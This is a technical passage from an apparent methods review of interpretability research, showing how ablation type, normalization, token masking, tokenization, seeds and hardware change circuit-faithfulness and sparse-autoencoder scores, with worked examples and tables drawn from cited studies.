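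In their guide to best practice in activation patching, Zhang and Nanda compared resampling against noise, ablating one layer against ablating several, and logit difference against probability. Miller and colleagues later covered more of the choices and doubted that one method could be correct for every purpose.

### The IOI circuit under other ablations

Miller and colleagues retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had scored 87%, using different methods. Depending on the method, the score could fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

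Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Ablating edges at specific token positions gave a median score well over 100%. This is awkward for the original result, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so this version arguably tests their claim best. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Scores also fell when Miller and colleagues stopped distinguishing between token positions.

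The circuit also scored consistently higher on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" than on the same sentences beginning "When Mary and John". The score rose steadily with the number of reference sentences used to compute the means. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template, so another team that knew only that the paper used mean ablation could easily get a different score.

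Scores varied widely between prompts even with the same method. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average partly because prompts where it was too strong offset prompts where it was too weak. Miller and colleagues recommend looking at the worst case as well as the average.

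### Two ways to average

The outliers depend on how researchers combine the prompts. Let *M* be the full model's logit difference on a prompt, *F* the difference when only the circuit is intact, and E the average over prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided, which gives a ratio of means:

100% × E[*F*] / E[*M*]

The alternative is to divide for each prompt and then average, which gives a mean of ratios:

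100% × E[*F* / *M*]

Here is an invented example with three prompts.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit / full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Mean | 2.83 | 2.33 | 117% |

The circuit seems to fall short of the model by the ratio of means, which is 2.33 / 2.83, or 82%, but seems to overshoot it by the mean of ratios, which is 117%. The two disagree because the full model's difference between the names is only 0.5 on the third prompt, so a small absolute error there becomes a large percentage. If that difference were 0.1, the mean of ratios would rise to 383%, while the ratio of means would rise only to 86%. The mean of ratios was also substantially higher than the ratio of means on the real IOI data.

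Some papers also subtract a baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a ratio of means, after subtracting the fully ablated model's score from both the numerator and the denominator. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) subtracts the corrupted run's score, leaves values over 100% as they are, and calls a circuit faithful if it reaches 85%. If the full model's difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3, the score without a baseline is 75%. With a baseline of 1, it is 2/3, or 67%. If the corrupted run favours the other name and has a difference of −4, the score is 7/8, or 88%, the only one of the three scores that passes the 85% threshold.

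### When the true circuit depends on the ablation

One way to find out which method gives the right answer is to test the methods on a model whose circuit is already known. Researchers can build such models with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of these models reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For y, x, z, x, w it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

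One edge in this model runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer, and the head uses it only for the position of each letter. Positions are the same for every string, so if researchers replace this edge's activation with one from another string, nothing changes and they leave the edge out of the circuit. If they replace it with zeros, the model loses the position information and fails, so they include the edge.

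Conmy and colleagues had used this model to test three automatic methods for finding circuits. Their answer key included the edge, which is correct for zero ablation, but their methods used resampling or approximated it. None recovered the full circuit. After Miller and colleagues changed the answer key to match resampling and adapted all three methods to work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

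So even when the program is fully known, the true circuit depends on whether researchers count working out positions as part of the task. The IOI circuit also depends on how the task is defined. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who want only the mechanism that selects the right name.

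Only some differences between metric specifications can be resolved by conversion. Two teams that number layers differently can convert each other's layer numbers, but if one team ablates with zeros and the other with means, their results cannot be converted because they measure different things. The reference sentences, the direction and the set also affect what is measured. Granularity and token positions should follow from the claim, so a circuit described as a set of edges should be tested at the edge level.

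### What later studies found

Miller and colleagues tested three published circuits and a few toy models. Work since 2024 supports their main point about components but suggests that the replacement value sometimes matters less.

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of random words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They took the core of edges shared by the circuits for words of different rarity and tested it in two ways. Accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept every outgoing edge of any component in the core, and between 0.12 and 0.62 when they kept only the selected edges. In the largest model, the gap was 85 percentage points. In a separate study of the IOI circuit, the stricter edge-level test had given higher scores. The two studies used different metrics,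 but the reversal suggests that no general correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

They also asked whether edges found only for words of a certain rarity helped most with those words. The advantage was small but statistically significant in every model under resampling, and not significant in any under mean ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage is probably a product of resampling. But in their three largest models, the advantage was bigger under mean ablation (5 to 7 percentage points) than under resampling (2 to 3), so the lack of significance may only reflect noisier measurements.

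Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much closer agreement between ablation methods. When they removed circuits from five models on six tasks, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was lower, at 0.80 to 0.86, for circuits made of single neurons. But they ablated the circuit itself, a small part of the model, whereas the IOI test replaces nearly everything else. They also did not repeat the comparison with resampling. Granularity changed their conclusions far more than the choice between zero and mean ablation did. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit when the circuits were made of heads and MLPs, and by 29.4 points more when they were made of neurons.

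Sometimes the replacement value makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies heads that let a model learn from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating these heads reduced accuracy on the altered task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacements were zeros, means or values computed for each example. An effect this large can hide differences between the methods, so the result is weak evidence about circuits with intermediate scores.

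Some recent papers account for this sensitivity in their reports. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same sets of heads by removing them and by patching in two directions, without assuming that one circuit holds under every method. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* studies how models refuse harmful requests, and its corrupted run uses the same prompt with the refusal direction removed from the activations. Because the circuit depends on that choice, the paper calls it a "reconstruction circuit" and does not assume that it shows how refusal normally arises from the prompt.

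### Matching sites between models

A full description of a site in one model is not enough to identify the corresponding site in another. The same layer number may not exist in the second model. GPT-2 small, for example, has no layer 12 when counting starts from zero. Matching heads by number is also unreliable, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

The usual alternative is relative depth. Counting layers from 0, the halfway point is the output of layer 12 in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and layer 17 in Qwen3-4B, which has 36. A paper still has to state its rule for matching layers, because different rules can select different layers. In a 12-layer model, the halfway point is the output of layer 5, but multiplying Gemma's layer index of 12 by 12/26 gives about 5.5, which rounds to layer 6.

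Trott proposes five ways components of different models might correspond. They might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit at the same absolute or relative depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. He tested timing and depth across nine seeds of four Pythia sizes, using a simple kind of attention head that attends to the previous token. He scored each head by the average share of its attention that went to that token.

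These heads consistently emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, in all four model sizes, but the layer they formed in varied. In the smallest model, it was layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. The layer was also inconsistent across sizes, with only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. A comparison at a fixed layer might therefore pair a head that performs the function with one that doesn't, even if the two models have the same architecture and training data.

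Trott holds that two components must at least do the same job to count as the same. Researchers could fix a test for the job in advance, apply it to every site in both models and compare the sites that pass. This introduces a different bias, since a larger model has more sites and so more chances of a high score by luck. The specification would need to include the test, the number of sites searched and the texts used for the search, which should differ from those used for the final score.

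Trott's evidence comes from one kind of head, identified by where it attends rather than by its effect on the output. His models also share a design and a training set, so depth may be an even worse guide across model families. Reporting the relative depth of the chosen site alongside the functional test would at least let later researchers check this.

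## How do normalization and tokenization change a score?

Two teams can apply the same SAE to the same site in the same model and report different scores because they scaled the activations differently or counted different tokens. The phrase "we normalized the activations" is ambiguous because it can refer to three operations. A transformer rescales vectors between its components, researchers often rescale activations before training an SAE, and they also divide a raw error by a reference value to get a percentage.

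### Normalization inside the model

The rescaling before attention heads and MLPs takes one of two main forms. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain, and adds a learned offset. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use RMSNorm, which has no subtraction:

RMSNorm(*x*) = √*d* · *g* · *x* / ‖*x*‖

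Here *d* is the number of coordinates, ‖*x*‖ is the vector's length (its norm), and *g* holds the gains, one per coordinate. Doubling *x* leaves the result unchanged, so a vector's direction matters far more to the next component than its norm. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) found that swapping the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their norms. However, an SAE on the residual stream receives the vector before this rescaling, so its input still includes the norm.

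Libraries such as TransformerLens can fold the normalization gains into the weights of the next component. For example, with a rescaled vector (1, 3), gains (2, 1) and next-layer weights (3, 5), the activation after the gains is (2, 3) and the output is 2×3 + 3×5 = 21. With folding, the activation stays at (1, 3), the weights become (6, 5), and the output is still 21. Folding therefore preserves the model's behavior but changes the activations that a probe or SAE receives at this site.

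The documentation of TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* lists a related option that subtracts the mean from all weights that write to the residual stream. A LayerNorm model's output stays the same, because LayerNorm would remove that mean anyway, but the residual stream changes. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a guide to the SAELens library, says it is often best to turn this option off. Another option centres the weights that produce the logits. This shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, which changes raw logits but not logit differences or probabilities.

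A specification should list the loading options along with the library version. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* records one of these options in the model's normalization type, which is "LN" or "RMS" when the gains are separate and "LNPre" or "RMSPre" after they are folded.

### Rescaling before SAE training

Activation norms vary greatly. Naihin and Stambler give typical values of about 58 at layer 9 of Qwen3-8B, 407 at layer 27, and 6.3 at layer 8 of Mistral-7B. This affects any SAE whose training penalizes large latent activations. Such an SAE minimizes

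‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

where *x̂* is the reconstruction, *f*ᵢ is the activation of latent *i*, and *λ* is the L1 coefficient, which controls how strongly training favours sparsity. If activations become seven times longer, as they roughly do between those two Qwen layers, the error term grows 49-fold but the penalty only sevenfold. The same *λ* then has a seventh of its former influence. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* describes this problem in GPT-2 small, where norms also differ between layers. Another team can't reuse an L1 coefficient without knowing the scale of the activations.

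The L1 value, Σ *f*ᵢ, is also ambiguous because it depends on how the SAE is scaled. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Aligned Training* that dividing an SAE's encoder by some number and multiplying its decoder by the same number leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 and a decoder vector of length 1. After rescaling by 10, the activation is 1 and the decoder vector has length 10, so the L1 value falls by 90% even though the reconstruction is the same. SAE designers prevent this by fixing all decoder vectors at length 1, or by multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder vector before summing. Readers can't interpret a reported L1 value unless the paper specifies the convention.

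Karvonen and colleagues divide all activations by one constant so that their mean squared norm is 1. After training, they fold the constant into the SAE's weights, so users can feed raw activations to the SAE. If a release neither folds in the constant nor states it, users will feed in activations with the wrong norm. Latents may then switch on too often or too rarely, which changes L0 as well as the error.

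Scale matters just as much in steering, where researchers add a multiple of some direction to the activations to change what the model does. A vector of length 10 would change the activations by 17% at layer 9 of Qwen3-8B, 2.5% at layer 27, and about 160% at layer 8 of Mistral-7B. Giving the steering strength in SAE units can add to the confusion. If the SAE's training data had been divided by 58, a strength of 5 in its units would be 290 in the model's units, and a team that added only 5 might well report that steering failed.

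Changing the strength of an edit can sharply change how often it works. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) edited five latents to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are", taking the new values from a sentence that needed the other verb. With one way of choosing the latents, the edit worked on 9% of GPT-2's test sentences at normal strength, 49% at double strength and none at half strength. In Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 32%, 73% and none. An unintended factor of two would be enough to turn a success into a failure. The record should state the length of the added vector, the typical norm at that site, and the tokens that received the addition.

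Norms can also influence what an SAE learns without affecting how much variance it explains. In a standard SAE, a latent's activation grows with the token's norm, so high-norm tokens can take up a large share of the dictionary. Naihin and Stambler compared a standard SAE with one that could learn to discount the norm. Both explained about 77% of the variance in Qwen3-8B's activations. When a probe could use only the best latent for each concept, its accuracy was 67% with the standard SAE and 81% with the other.

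### Turning an error into a percentage

A raw reconstruction error is hard to compare between sites with norms of 6.3 and 407, so researchers divide it by how much the activations vary:

normalized error = Σ ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ ‖*x* − *μ*‖²

explained variance = 1 − normalized error

The sums run over all tokens counted, and *μ* is the mean activation. An SAE that always output the mean would score 0, and a worse one below 0. Brzozowski and Chung use this definition, as do Delisle and Tan, who call the normalized error the "fraction of variance unexplained".

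Other papers use similar names for different quantities. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports an "explained variance" whose denominator does not subtract the mean, and acknowledges that this is a share of the squared norm rather than of the variance. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error in each coordinate, which ignores any error that is the same on every token. The table applies all three formulas to one invented case. The activations have a variance of 1 and a mean with a squared length of 1. The average squared error is 0.3, of which 0.1 comes from a constant offset.

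| Formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x* − *μ*‖² | 1 − 0.3 / 1 | 70% |
| 1 − Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x*‖² | 1 − 0.3 / 2 | 85% |
| 1 − Σ Var(*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ) / Σ Var(*x*ᵢ) | 1 − 0.2 / 1 | 80% |

Even with an agreed formula, the score depends on which tokens are used to compute the variance. The standard SAE that Naihin and Stambler trained scores 0.77 overall but −184 on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms. They attribute the low score to the denominator, which is the variance within that quarter and is small compared with the overall variance. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they also report that the SAE's reconstructions in this quarter are 9.5 times as long as the inputs. Errors that large on the longest vectors should pull the overall score far below zero. The figures may come from different tokens or different kinds of average.

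Loss recovered has a similar problem. Let *H* be the model's loss in predicting the next token, *H*\* its loss when SAE reconstructions replace the activations, and *H*₀ its loss after an ablation:

loss recovered = (*H*₀ − *H*\*) / (*H*₀ − *H*)

Karvonen and colleagues ablate with zeros, as do Brzozowski and Chung, but the formula works with any ablation. In an illustrative example with two SAEs, the model's normal loss is 3.0. Zero ablation raises it to 12, and mean ablation raises it to 6.

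| | Loss with the SAE | Recovered, zero ablation | Recovered, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 3.3 | 96.7% | 90% |
| SAE B | 3.6 | 93.3% | 80% |

For SAE A, the calculations are (12 − 3.3) / (12 − 3) and (6 − 3.3) / (6 − 3). SAE B raises the loss twice as much as SAE A in both columns, but the two look almost equally good under zero ablation because it raises the loss so much more. Readers could compute either percentage if they had all three losses and knew which ablation was used. Delisle and Tan report the increase in loss without using an ablation, which would give 0.3 for SAE A.

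### Why the first token is so large

A head's attention across tokens must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. In many trained transformers, such heads attend mostly to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Every later token can attend to the first token, and its activation does not depend on the rest of the text because a token cannot attend to later tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarizes several explanations for sinks. One is that they absorb surplus attention without contributing to the computation. Another is that attending to the first token keeps the representations of different tokens from blending together over many layers.

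Sink tokens often have massive activations, with a few coordinates many times larger than usual. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), normalization turns these activations into nearly constant vectors, which lets attention heads treat them as sinks. The effect on a score depends on the layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in a single layer. Delisle and Tan tracked their influence in Pythia-160M by measuring the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. That share was 10% after layer 0, 59% after layer 2, 93% after layer 3 and 45% after layer 10. In untrained copies of the model, it never exceeded about 5%.

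One such token can dominate explained variance. Suppose 99 ordinary tokens each have a squared distance from the mean of 1 and a squared error of 0.3, and one BOS token has a squared distance of 10,000 and a squared error of 100.

| Tokens counted | Total error | Total variance | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 100 | 129.7 | 10,099 | 98.7% |
| 99 ordinary tokens | 29.7 | 99 | 70% |

The BOS token supplies 99% of the variance, and its reconstruction error is only 1% of its squared distance from the mean. Some evaluation code instead calculates the ratio for each token and then averages the ratios, which gives 70.3% with the BOS token included because every token has equal weight.

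Real SAEs can show an even larger gap. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. The first principal component held 99.89% of that variance, and the SAEs reproduced it almost perfectly. Of the variance in all other directions, they left 33% unexplained. The two error figures are related by

total error ≈ (1 − *w*) × error outside the main direction

where *w* is the main direction's share of the variance. Here 0.0011 × 0.33 is about 0.0004, or 0.04%.

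Rescaling each token separately largely removes this distortion. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 do so by centring each vector's coordinates and dividing by its norm. Delisle and Tan evaluated one of these SAEs on both scales. The normalized error outside the main direction was 10.9 times the total normalized error on the original scale and 1.03 times on the rescaled activations. Researchers who rescale each token should report which scale they used to measure the error.

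### Which tokens to count

SAEBench is a good example of a stated masking rule. Karvonen and colleagues mask BOS, end-of-text (EOS) and padding tokens in every evaluation because some existing SAEs, including those of Lieberum and colleagues, were not trained on them. The core scores use OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, cut into sequences of 128 tokens. Loss recovered is computed on 3,200 sequences and L0 on 32,000, or about 410,000 and 4.1 million tokens before masking.

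A rule based on special tokens does not work equally well for every model. The table shows the share of variance along the main direction in Delisle and Tan's tests on 128-token texts. A dash means they did not run the test.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | BOS switched off, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 8.8% |
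| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | – |

Dropping the first position solves the problem in GPT-2 and Llama but barely helps in Qwen or Pythia, where other tokens also have massive activations. In Gemma, the share fell to 14.9% only when Delisle and Tan removed all special tokens as well.

Switching BOS off made the main direction slightly more dominant in Llama, where it still held 91% of the variance without the first position, but nearly eliminated it in Gemma. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) likewise found massive activations in Gemma-2-2B only when BOS was present. It also found that every Gemma model it tested predicted text worse without BOS, so the cleaner score obtained by switching the token off describes a model that is not working properly.

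A cutoff based on the norm can catch massive activations wherever they occur. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* drops the BOS position, then every token whose squared norm is more than 20 times the layer's median. In Qwen3-8B, a text sometimes has a second massive token. In one dataset it is usually a digit, and in another it is the first content word after a short opening token. The squaring matters because 20 times the median squared norm is only about 4.5 times the median norm.

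Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, was trained with extreme activations removed, but the cutoff was not published. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on six of these SAEs. The table gives explained variance for the three that use the smaller of two sparsity settings.

| Layer | All tokens | Cutoff 5× | Cutoff 10× | Cutoff 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −2% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
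| 18 | 77% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 30 | 93% | 72% | 72% | 93% |

At layers 7 and 18, any of the cutoffs would work. At layer 30, the largest cutoff removed no tokens, so the score was 93% instead of 72%. Including the extreme tokens lowered the score at layer 7 but raised it at layers 18 and 30, so when a paper doesn't state its exclusion rule, readers cannot correct for this by assuming that the reported score is too high.

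A model may still depend on these tokens even when a metric masks them. When Delisle and Tan fixed the main direction's value at its overall average in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61, but it stayed at 2.60 when they used the average for each token position. In that model, this direction seems to carry almost nothing specific to the text, but the model needs it to be large at the right positions. A bad reconstruction of one sink token can spoil the predictions at every later position, so a specification for loss recovered should say whether the masked tokens kept their original activations, as well as whether their predictions counted towards the average.

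The choice of which tokens to count also affects which latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of GPT-2 SAEs by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. Only 5.5% of the top 50 had a close match in an SAE trained from another seed. When they excluded the first token position from the ranking calculation, 70% of the top 50 had a close match, although the SAEs were the same.

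### Truncation and packing

Researchers usually cut long texts to a fixed length, and they may also pack short texts into one long input with an EOS token between them. Both choices determine how many first positions the data contains. Delisle and Tan measured the effect on a published SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M.

| Input length | Tokens counted | Explained variance | Explained outside the main direction |
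|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | all | 97.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 | without the first | 96.0% | 79.7% |
| 512 | all | 93.7% | 81.1% |
| 512 | without the first | 91.4% | 80.9% |
| 2,049, packed | all | 88.1% | 82.2% |

For the same SAE, the unexplained share is 2.4% with the shortest inputs and 11.9% with the longest. The SAE does best on short inputs by the usual score, but when the main direction is excluded, it does slightly better on long ones. Comparing one paper's SAE at 128 tokens with another's at 2,049 could easily make the worse SAE look better.

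Truncation matters for probes too. Karvonen and colleagues average latent activations over all non-padding tokens in a text of up to 128 tokens. For computer code, they first skip the opening 150 characters as a rough attempt to avoid licence notices that could reveal the answer. If researchers average raw activations instead, a BOS token can reveal how long the text is. If an ordinary token has norm 1 and the BOS token has norm 100, the BOS token contributes a vector of norm 1 to the average of a 100-token text but of norm 5 to that of a 20-token text. A probe could therefore succeed by learning which class has shorter texts.

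Delisle and Tan's results suggest that other probes are less sensitive. They trained SAEs with the main direction removed from the input and compared them with standard SAEs on four text classification datasets, using 20 latents per probe. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in every model.

### Differences between tokenizers

Every model family has its own rules for splitting text into tokens, and these rules affect what an SAE learns. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that SAEs use some latents to reconstruct the current token, regardless of its context. An SAE trained on one model may therefore partly reflect that model's vocabulary.

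Losses per token are also hard to compare between models with different tokenizers. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 240 on the same passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their losses per token are 2.4 and 3.0, although they predict the passage equally well. An SAE that adds 24 to the total would raise the loss per token by 0.24 in one model and 0.30 in the other. Reporting the loss per character or byte avoids this, and loss recovered is unaffected because the token count cancels. On ordinary English the difference may be small. For the same 256 sequences from Wikipedia, Delisle and Tan's models made between 17,558 and 18,097 predictions, a range of about 3%.

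Circuit scores are more sensitive to tokenization because they often depend on the logit of one particular token. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Mary" with and without a leading space. In the IOI sentence, the right answer after "flowers for" is the version with the space, so a script that looks up "Mary" without it reads the wrong logit. If the prompt already ends in a space, the expected token changes. The record should give token IDs, or at least show the spaces.

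Names that split into several tokens cause a different error. If a tokenizer split "Marina" and "Marcus" into "Mar" plus an ending, a logit difference based on the first token would be zero, whatever probability the model assigned to each full name. Researchers can use only single-token names or add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each name, but these are different tests. Filtering also changes the dataset from model to model. For their verb experiment, Delisle and Tan kept only sentence pairs with equal numbers of tokens and matching word positions. This filter may explain why they had 512 test sentences for GPT-2 but 264 for Pythia-1.4B. When Karvonen and colleagues intervene on a name or place, they keep the multi-token cases and change only the final token.

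Chat models also use a template that surrounds each message with markers showing who is speaking, and it may insert a default system prompt. A probe that reads "the last token of the prompt" may therefore read a marker instead of the user's last word. Some templates already include BOS, so a tokenizer that adds its own will produce two. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found that SAEs trained on a base model mostly worked on the matching chat version, and vice versa. They failed on tokens with extreme norms, such as BOS. These tokens made up less than 1% of activations but caused cascading errors, and the researchers had to filter them out for much of the analysis.

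For a chat model, the safest record is the complete list of token IDs for a few prompts, with every token that counts toward the score marked. A second team could compare this list with its own before running anything and catch a doubled BOS, a missing space or a changed template.

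## How much does a score move with the seed and the sample?

Two teams can agree on the site, the ablation, the scaling and the tokens and still get different scores, because most interpretability experiments involve random choices, such as the starting weights of an SAE or the texts drawn for a test. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so reusing the seed repeats the same choices. Reporting a seed is only informative if readers know which choices it controlled.

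| What varies | Example | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | starting weights of an SAE or probe | model, data, method |
| Evaluation seed | which latents or texts a test draws | the trained SAE |
| Sample of inputs | the particular IOI sentences | model and method |
| Numerical conditions | GPU, number format, batch size | everything else, including all seeds |

Repeating a measurement over one of these gives no estimate of the others.

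### Hardware, precision and batch size

Computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the type of GPU and on the batch size, which is the number of texts the GPU processes together. The number format also affects rounding. The common format bfloat16 keeps between two and three significant digits, float16 about three, and float32 about seven.

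In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four language models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The models always chose the most probable next token, so no seed was involved. On a benchmark of only 30 competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups in bfloat16 and zero in float32. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in bfloat16 was about 1 point.

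Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same output. In *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, all 48 target images changed when the model generated them in a batch instead of alone, although exact repeats of the same batch matched. With one of the generators, switching to another GPU changed every image.

Interpretability scores can stay nearly constant when the batch size or number format changes. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on activations from three models to classify film reviews and detect spam, then tested each probe under other batch sizes and number formats. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of predictions changed. In float32, changing the batch size alone changed none of 201,960 predictions.

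The verdicts were less stable when the probes were run on text that the model had generated. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 caused 25% of the texts to diverge by the twentieth generated token. At that point, verdicts changed on 12.9% of the texts that had diverged and on 0.15% of those that had not, so rounding affected the verdicts mainly by changing the generated text. Accuracy moved by only 0.31 points while 2.76% of verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

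Metrics computed on a fixed text, such as loss recovered, should behave more like Khatri's prompt case. Steering and introspection experiments, where the model writes an answer, are closer to the other case. The two tasks were easy, though, and a probe for rare cases near its decision threshold would probably be more sensitive. A number format can also make a measurement unusable. Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number float16 can hold, so Khatri had to discard every result for that model in float16.

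### Running the same test five times

For SAE metrics, the random choices inside the test often add more noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, which Chanin co-wrote with Karvonen and colleagues. The audit ran each test five times, with different seeds, on one SAE with about 65,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

Sparse probing, which limits a probe to a few latents, uses 5 datasets by default and 113 in a later version called sae-probes. RAVEL measures whether editing latents can change one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without changing other facts about it.

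The two remaining tests use ablation. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a probe on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male, so it may detect gender instead of profession. They then ablate the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they train a probe for each of several professions, ablate the latents that most affect one probe, and measure how much more that probe degrades than the others. Both scores depend on how many latents the researchers ablate.

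| Metric | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentangle score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
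| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

Some of this noise comes from which latents the test samples. The automated interpretability score is computed on 1,000 randomly chosen latents. Using the same 1,000 every time halved the score's standard deviation on this SAE but made little or no difference on three others.

### The smallest difference worth reporting

The last column of the table applies when a researcher scores two SAEs once each. If a metric's scores have a standard deviation of *σ*, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of *σ*√2, because the variances add. A researcher who knew *σ* exactly could use the usual 95% multiplier of 1.96. The scores of two equally good SAEs would differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × *σ*, or 2.77*σ*, only 5% of the time.

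But Chanin had only an estimate of *σ*, called *s*, from five runs. The t-distribution allows for that uncertainty, and for five runs it replaces 1.96 with 2.776:

smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

For sae-probes with five latents, the threshold for a reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.002, or about 0.008. An SAE that scored 0.810 would be reliably better than one that scored 0.800, but an SAE that scored 0.805 would not. For SCR with 500 latents, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.022, or about 0.086, so an SAE would need to score above 0.437 to be reliably better than one that scored 0.351. For TPP with 50 latents, an SAE would need nearly double the other's score.

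Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. For *S* runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula is

*t* × *s* × √(2/*S*)

where *t* is 2.776 for three runs and 2.306 for five. The threshold is then about 2.27*s* for three runs and 1.46*s* for five. The paper prints 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, which are the values without the factor of √2, so anyone who uses the printed figures will accept differences that are too small.

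The thresholds also don't transfer well between SAEs. Chanin reports that *s* varies by up to about twofold across four SAEs, but in the detailed results for SCR with 500 latents, *s* ranges from 0.007 on a Llama SAE to 0.060 on a GPT-2 small SAE. The threshold for the GPT-2 small SAE is therefore 0.236, which is higher than its score of 0.222. Researchers who want to use a noisy metric should measure *s* on their own SAE.

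### Training the SAE again

These thresholds can show that one trained SAE scores higher than another, but not that its design is better, because the same design might have scored differently with other starting weights.

Chanin compared four Matryoshka SAE designs, each trained from three seeds. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries so that the first part of the dictionary also works without the rest. The designs differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used. For each of 34 metrics, many of them the same test at different settings, Chanin divided the variation in scores into differences between designs, between training seeds, and between snapshots from a single training run.

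The design accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 metrics. Pure noise would exceed 20% less than once in a thousand tries. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's disentangle score. For default sparse probing with one latent, the design accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%.

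Nine of the 34 metrics gave a different best design for each of the three seeds, fewer than the about 13 (38%) expected if every winner were random. The variance shares are better evidence of how much scores move with the seed.

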